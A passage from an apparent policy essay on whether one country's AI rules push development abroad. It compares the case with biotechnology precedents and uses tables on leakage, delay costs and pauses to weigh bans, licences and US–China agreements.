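The largest developers do meet two other conditions. They have offices abroad and can split work between offices. A company in Munich that dislikes a new law can therefore hire its next team in Zurich without closing the Munich office.

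Unpredictable law should matter less for an AI model than it did for a German drug, because a drug's development spanned several governments, while a model is out of date within about a year. Data centres last much longer, so their owners face the same legal uncertainty that Hoechst did in Hesse.

The German drug industry is therefore a better guide than the collapse of GM crop research to what one country's AI rules would do. Existing teams would mostly stay, and companies would put new ones abroad.

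### Four ways to write the rule

The table gives a rough judgement of what would happen if one country acted alone.

| Rule | What a developer gains by moving | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training models above a certain size | The work becomes legal | Relocation or diversion from most countries, partly cancellation in the United States |
| Licence to train | It saves the cost and the wait | Little movement if licences are quick and predictable, diversion if they are not |
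| Duty tied to sale | Nothing, unless it also gives up the customers | Late or missing products |
| Limit on chips | Nothing, if the limit follows the company | Delay and cancellation for companies without access |

A ban on AI training would be harsher than most of the location-based rules in the biotechnology cases. American stem cell scientists could replace federal money with private donations, but private funding would not get a developer around a ban. A tax is milder, but it can also push computing abroad. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that taxes on data centres encourage companies to move computing to places with lower taxes, unless those places adopt the tax too.

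Governments can also make a licence requirement or a ban apply to a company wherever it operates. A country could require developers headquartered there to get a licence wherever they train their models, much as the American chip rule of November 2026 covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. To avoid the requirement, a developer would have to move its headquarters as well as its computing.

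Another option is to regulate the companies that rent out chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that these compute providers keep records, check who their customers are and help enforce the rules. Data centres are hard to move, so rules are easier to enforce on providers than on their customers. But customers can still use a provider in another country, and *Governing Through the Cloud* concedes that governments need better ways to keep businesses in places with stricter rules.

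### Would strict rules export influence as well as work?

A government that loses its AI developers may lose oversight as well as jobs. It can inspect a data centre on its own territory, question the staff and demand reports before a model reaches the public. If the next centre is built abroad, another government decides whether anyone does these things. *Frontier AI Regulation* warned in 2023 that rules could be counterproductive for this reason. OpenAI has made a commercial version of the argument to governments. Abiri quotes its warning about "regulatory arbitrage" and its statement to the British government that talent will concentrate where companies train their models.

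OpenAI would benefit from lighter rules, so its warning is weak evidence. But the argument about influence doesn't depend on OpenAI, and the biotechnology cases give it some support. After Europe stopped approving GM crops, farmers elsewhere more than tripled the area they planted with them, and Europeans had little influence over how those crops were grown beyond deciding what to import.

Abiri replies that the places that might receive the work have rules too. China has required security assessments for generative AI since 2023, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while the authorities completed one. Abiri also cites Bradford, who blames Europe's technology gap mainly on weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law, restrictive immigration and rigid labour markets. Finally, Abiri argues that good rules can speed up work, citing IBM's report that common standards for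 recording where data came from cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58%. That is one company's figure for one administrative task, so it is weak evidence about rules for frontier models.

Abiri mainly argues that leads in AI don't last. On a public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. If a lead disappears in months, a country gains little by giving up safety rules to extend it. But the same figures also support the case against safety rules, because a country that slows down will lose its lead within months. Which case is stronger depends on how useful a short lead is. It would be very useful if, for example, the leader could use it to secure its computer networks before others had equally good hacking tools.

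The argument that regulation pushes research abroad is weaker for most European countries because they have few frontier AI developers to lose. They risk never attracting companies, but the causes Bradford lists would keep companies away under any AI law.

### Rules that travel with the product or the chip

A company that wants to sell in Europe can make one version of its product that follows European rules and sell it everywhere, or make a separate version for Europe. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, lists five conditions that favour a single version: a large market, strict rules, a capable regulator, customers who will keep buying if the product becomes more expensive or slightly worse, and a high cost of keeping two versions.

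An invented example illustrates the last condition. Suppose a developer already has a version that complies with European law. Selling only that version worldwide would lose €10 million of sales to customers who prefer a less restricted model, while building and maintaining a second version would cost €30 million. The developer would sell the European version everywhere. If the second version cost only €5 million, the developer would offer both.

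The cost of making a separate version for one market depends on how early in development it has to differ. An age check is cheap to add in one country, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023. Using different training data for Europe would mean training the model twice. Evaluations for dangerous abilities test the model itself, so results obtained for Europe also apply to the same model in Canada. Some of the AI Act's duties for the most capable models should therefore benefit people outside the EU, even if no other country copies the law.

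Siegmann and Anderljung wrote before the EU had settled its rules for general-purpose models. They expected EU rules to have worldwide effects on products such as medical devices and some software for managing workers, and fewer on credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional. They also expected companies to abandon a market if compliance cost too much. So far, large AI companies have more often delayed European releases than left the market.

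Rules on sales work least well when the danger arises before a sale. The AI Act exempts most research before release, and a model that a company uses only internally may never reach the market. This gap could soon matter. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). A developer could use such a system to improve its next model without offering the system to customers.

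Rules on chips reach further, because a developer needs chips whether or not it sells anything. But they depend on chips staying scarce and on governments controlling the supply, which in practice only the United States and a few allies can do. They also encourage companies to use fewer chips. Abiri cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which matched an OpenAI model with a training run that cost about $6 million, although its full development costs were probably much higher.

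### Slowing down as the aim

Opponents of GM crops did not regard cancelled trials as a loss, and some people would feel the same about halting AI development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the reasoning behind such proposals, which is that development should wait because nobody, including regulators, yet knows how to make very advanced AI follow human values.

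People who hold this view count a rule that cancels training runs as a success. Some of them take encouragement from the campaign against GM crops. The protesters faced rich companies, had no disaster to point to, and often held only small protests, yet governments stopped approving the crops for years. But many people already use AI every day, whereas GM crops offered shoppers little beyond a slightly lower price. European governments also did not think they were in an arms race over GM crops.

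Critics reply that a country that stops alone only helps its rivals. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argued that a unilateral ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tested this objection with a model of two states that can each race or pause. They assume that a state that races has a 15% risk of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and that the catastrophe would harm both states.

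Whether the two governments race or pause depends on how bad each thinks the catastrophe would be compared with the prize for winning. If it seems mild, both race, and if it seems very bad, each pauses even if the other does not. In between, each may prefer to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake. The think tank's objection is right in only some of these situations.

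Roussel and colleagues admit that the conditions for a pause look limited today. Governments act on the danger they perceive, and we can't learn from the model what the Chinese or American government believes. Two of the paper's seven contributors work for the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban.

Others doubt that governments can restrict AI at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that directing AI's development may be more feasible than limiting its abilities. The comparable policy for GM crops would have been to encourage some traits and discourage others. The EU's 2026 regulation does this by denying the lighter rules to weedkiller-tolerant plants.

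### Harm that crosses borders

The feared harm from a GM crop is largely local. Pollen from modified oilseed rape may reach a neighbour's field or nearby wild plants, but it can't reach Normandy from Argentina. For a French government worried about its own countryside, moving a trial to Argentina was therefore as good as cancelling it. The protection was incomplete, since seeds travel and Europe imports GM feed.

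Some AI harms are local too. If a hospital in Lyon uses faulty diagnostic software, its patients suffer, and a French rule on the software's sale or use can protect them. But a criminal can use a model trained in any country to attack the hospital's computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harm may occur in a different country from the one where the system was developed. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), even states with strong rules remain exposed, because they share data, infrastructure and supply chains with the rest of the world.

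Suppose a country bans 100 equally dangerous projects. If the harm is local, the country avoids all of it at any leakage rate, but if the harm is global, the ban removes only the part that doesn't reappear abroad. Projects may also become more dangerous when they move to a country with weaker supervision, so the fourth column assumes that the danger doubles.

The last column shows the results for a licence, instead of a ban, that halves the danger of every project that stays. The calculation assumes that 20 of the 100 projects disappear from the country, and that any that reappear abroad are as dangerous as before. Every figure is the reduction in harm to the regulating country.

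| Leakage rate | Ban, local harm | Ban, global harm | Ban, global harm, twice the danger abroad | Licence, global harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 58% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% | −80% | 42% |

If leakage is 90% and projects are twice as dangerous abroad, the ban increases harm by 80%, because 90 of every 100 banned projects reappear abroad and do as much harm as 180 would have done at home. In general, if projects are *m* times as dangerous abroad, a ban reduces global harm only if the leakage rate is below 1/*m*, which is about 33% for projects three times as dangerous.

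The licence reduces danger less than the ban at 10% leakage, but more at 90%, when the ban drives most developers away while the licence keeps most of them and makes them safer. So a government should prefer a rule its developers will accept if it expects a ban to push much of the work abroad and fears harm that crosses borders. If it expects little work to move and only wants to reduce danger, a ban is better.

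Nobody has measured the leakage rate for frontier AI. The nearest figures come from the study of American work visas, which found that companies on average replaced about 40% of the lost jobs by hiring abroad, and the most international companies replaced about 90%. Like the most international companies, AI developers have foreign offices, but they also need scarce chips, which software companies in 2004 did not.

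### What does a delay of six or twelve months mean?

A leakage rate counts projects but doesn't measure time, and in AI a few months can matter a great deal. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, in hours of skilled human work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate a slower rate for closed models, one doubling every 5.5 months. The table shows how much the task length of frontier models grows while a developer makes no progress.

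| Time lost | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 months | 10.1 times | 4.5 times |

Suppose a developer's best model can do 10-hour tasks, and the developer loses a year by moving abroad. At the faster rate, its competitors' models could do tasks of about 100 hours by the time it started again. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would also have overtaken it. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared the scores of open and closed models and found that the best open one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December. A developer that stopped for six months would therefore return with a model about three months behind one that its customers could download.

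How far open models lag depends on the measure. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for hacking skills. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real lag longer.

The task lengths are also less certain than the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that errors in the human times could shift the lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. More seriously, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths on real work than METR's tests suggest, and that at OpenAI they grew much more slowly between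 June and October. If Naam is right, a lost year matters less than the table shows.

Even at the slower rate, AI advances fast enough that a developer has a strong reason not to stop work in order to move, but that speed also makes slow permits more damaging. Suppose a licence delays every new model by two months, while moving delays work once, by six months. A developer that moves recovers the lost time after three models, or a year and a half if it releases one every six months. If the licence takes two weeks, recovering the time takes twelve models, or six years. Frontier developers should therefore be even more sensitive to waiting times than German drug makers were.

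For governments that want to delay a dangerous AI ability, the effect of a pause depends on how far behind foreign developers are. If every developer in the leading country stops for 12 months, but foreign developers are three months behind and carry on at the same pace, the ability arrives only three months late. The other nine months add no further delay, and the country loses its lead.

The foreign developers might slow down, however, because they learn partly from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause, separates a follower's own research from what it copies. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If *u* is the ratio of progress from copying to progress from own research when the leader stops, the follower needs (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u* times its original lag to catch up. With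 *u* = 4, meaning copying supplies four-fifths of its progress, the result is about 2, so a follower six months behind would need about 12 months and one three months behind would need about six.

Gan derived a copying share of 81% from an assumed 12-month catch-up time, taken from the AI Futures Project, rather than by measuring how much followers copy. Chinese developers' use of distillation makes a large share plausible, but the best of them also do a good deal of original research.

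Gan also finds that a rule can reduce the danger at home and still increase it worldwide. In the model, a monthly ceiling on risk slows the leader most in the late stages, when its systems are most powerful. The follower can then catch up while both have dangerous systems, and Gan assumes the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader.

### One state, a group of states, or the United States alone

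A ban's global effect depends on the country's share of the work and on how much of that work would reappear elsewhere. The table multiplies each group's approximate share of the AI compute sold since 2022 by the fraction of the work that would not reappear. Compute is only a rough measure of frontier development, which is even more concentrated in the United States.

| Who bans | Share of world compute | World reduction at 10% leakage | At 50% | At 90% |
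|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country with 2% | 2% | 1.8% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Every country except the United States and China | 18% | 16% | 9% | 2% |
| The United States | 72% | 65% | 36% | 7% |
| The United States and China | 82% | 74% | 41% | 8% |

Banning AI training in a medium-sized country would do very little to reduce global harm, even if no AI work moved abroad. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes a dilemma for Britain, where strict and broad rules could deny people the benefits of AI without much reducing the global risk, but doing nothing would leave them with few defences. A medium-sized country gets more from rules on sale and use, which deal with local harm, and from preparing its hospitals and power networks for attacks from abroad.

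A group such as the EU offers companies a larger market than any one member does, and members that share a rule can't draw developers from each other by relaxing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists less sovereignty, fewer chances to try different rules and long negotiations as drawbacks of coordination. Spanish breeders faced some of these drawbacks during the halt on GM crop approvals.

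The United States is the only country whose own rules could substantially slow frontier AI development, because its developers have few other places to move and it controls the supply of chips. It could also end a race among its own companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories competing for a commercial prize and finds that the competition makes them develop faster than they would under a common rule. Removing the competition closes more than 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and following the common rule. The calculation leaves out Chinese competitors, who would still be racing.

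In Gan's model, which includes a foreign competitor, the probability of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. This is high partly because Gan assumes, pessimistically, that a single country developing at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months, the probability falls to 29%, and if both pause, to 27%. A short pause by the United States alone would thus achieve nearly as much as a joint one, because the follower needs the whole year to catch up. After 12 months the follower overtakes, so a longer pause would have to be joint.

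These figures depend heavily on what happens afterwards. A joint 24-month pause lowers the probability to 7% if the first country to build the most advanced AI can then prevent a catastrophe anywhere. If instead each country's development stays dangerous until it finishes, the probability is 79%, and the two extra years achieve almost nothing.

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that the two could persuade other countries to join, or hold back AI development in any that refused. They would have to detect cheating in time, which gets harder during a pause in Gan's model because both countries keep adding chips. If the country that was behind cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up, but after two years of pause it would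 need less than six. Under Gan's cost assumptions, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months unless monitoring becomes cheaper or both sides do more safety research.

Such an agreement also needs a way to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers replacing competing companies with one international project. Without rivals, the project could spend more on safety, but it would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become more powerful than any of its founding states.

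Safety research is the easiest thing for a country to do alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that one country's work could make every country's practices safer. If Britain finds a better way to test models for dangerous abilities, developers in California and Beijing can use it too, so in this case leakage benefits everyone.
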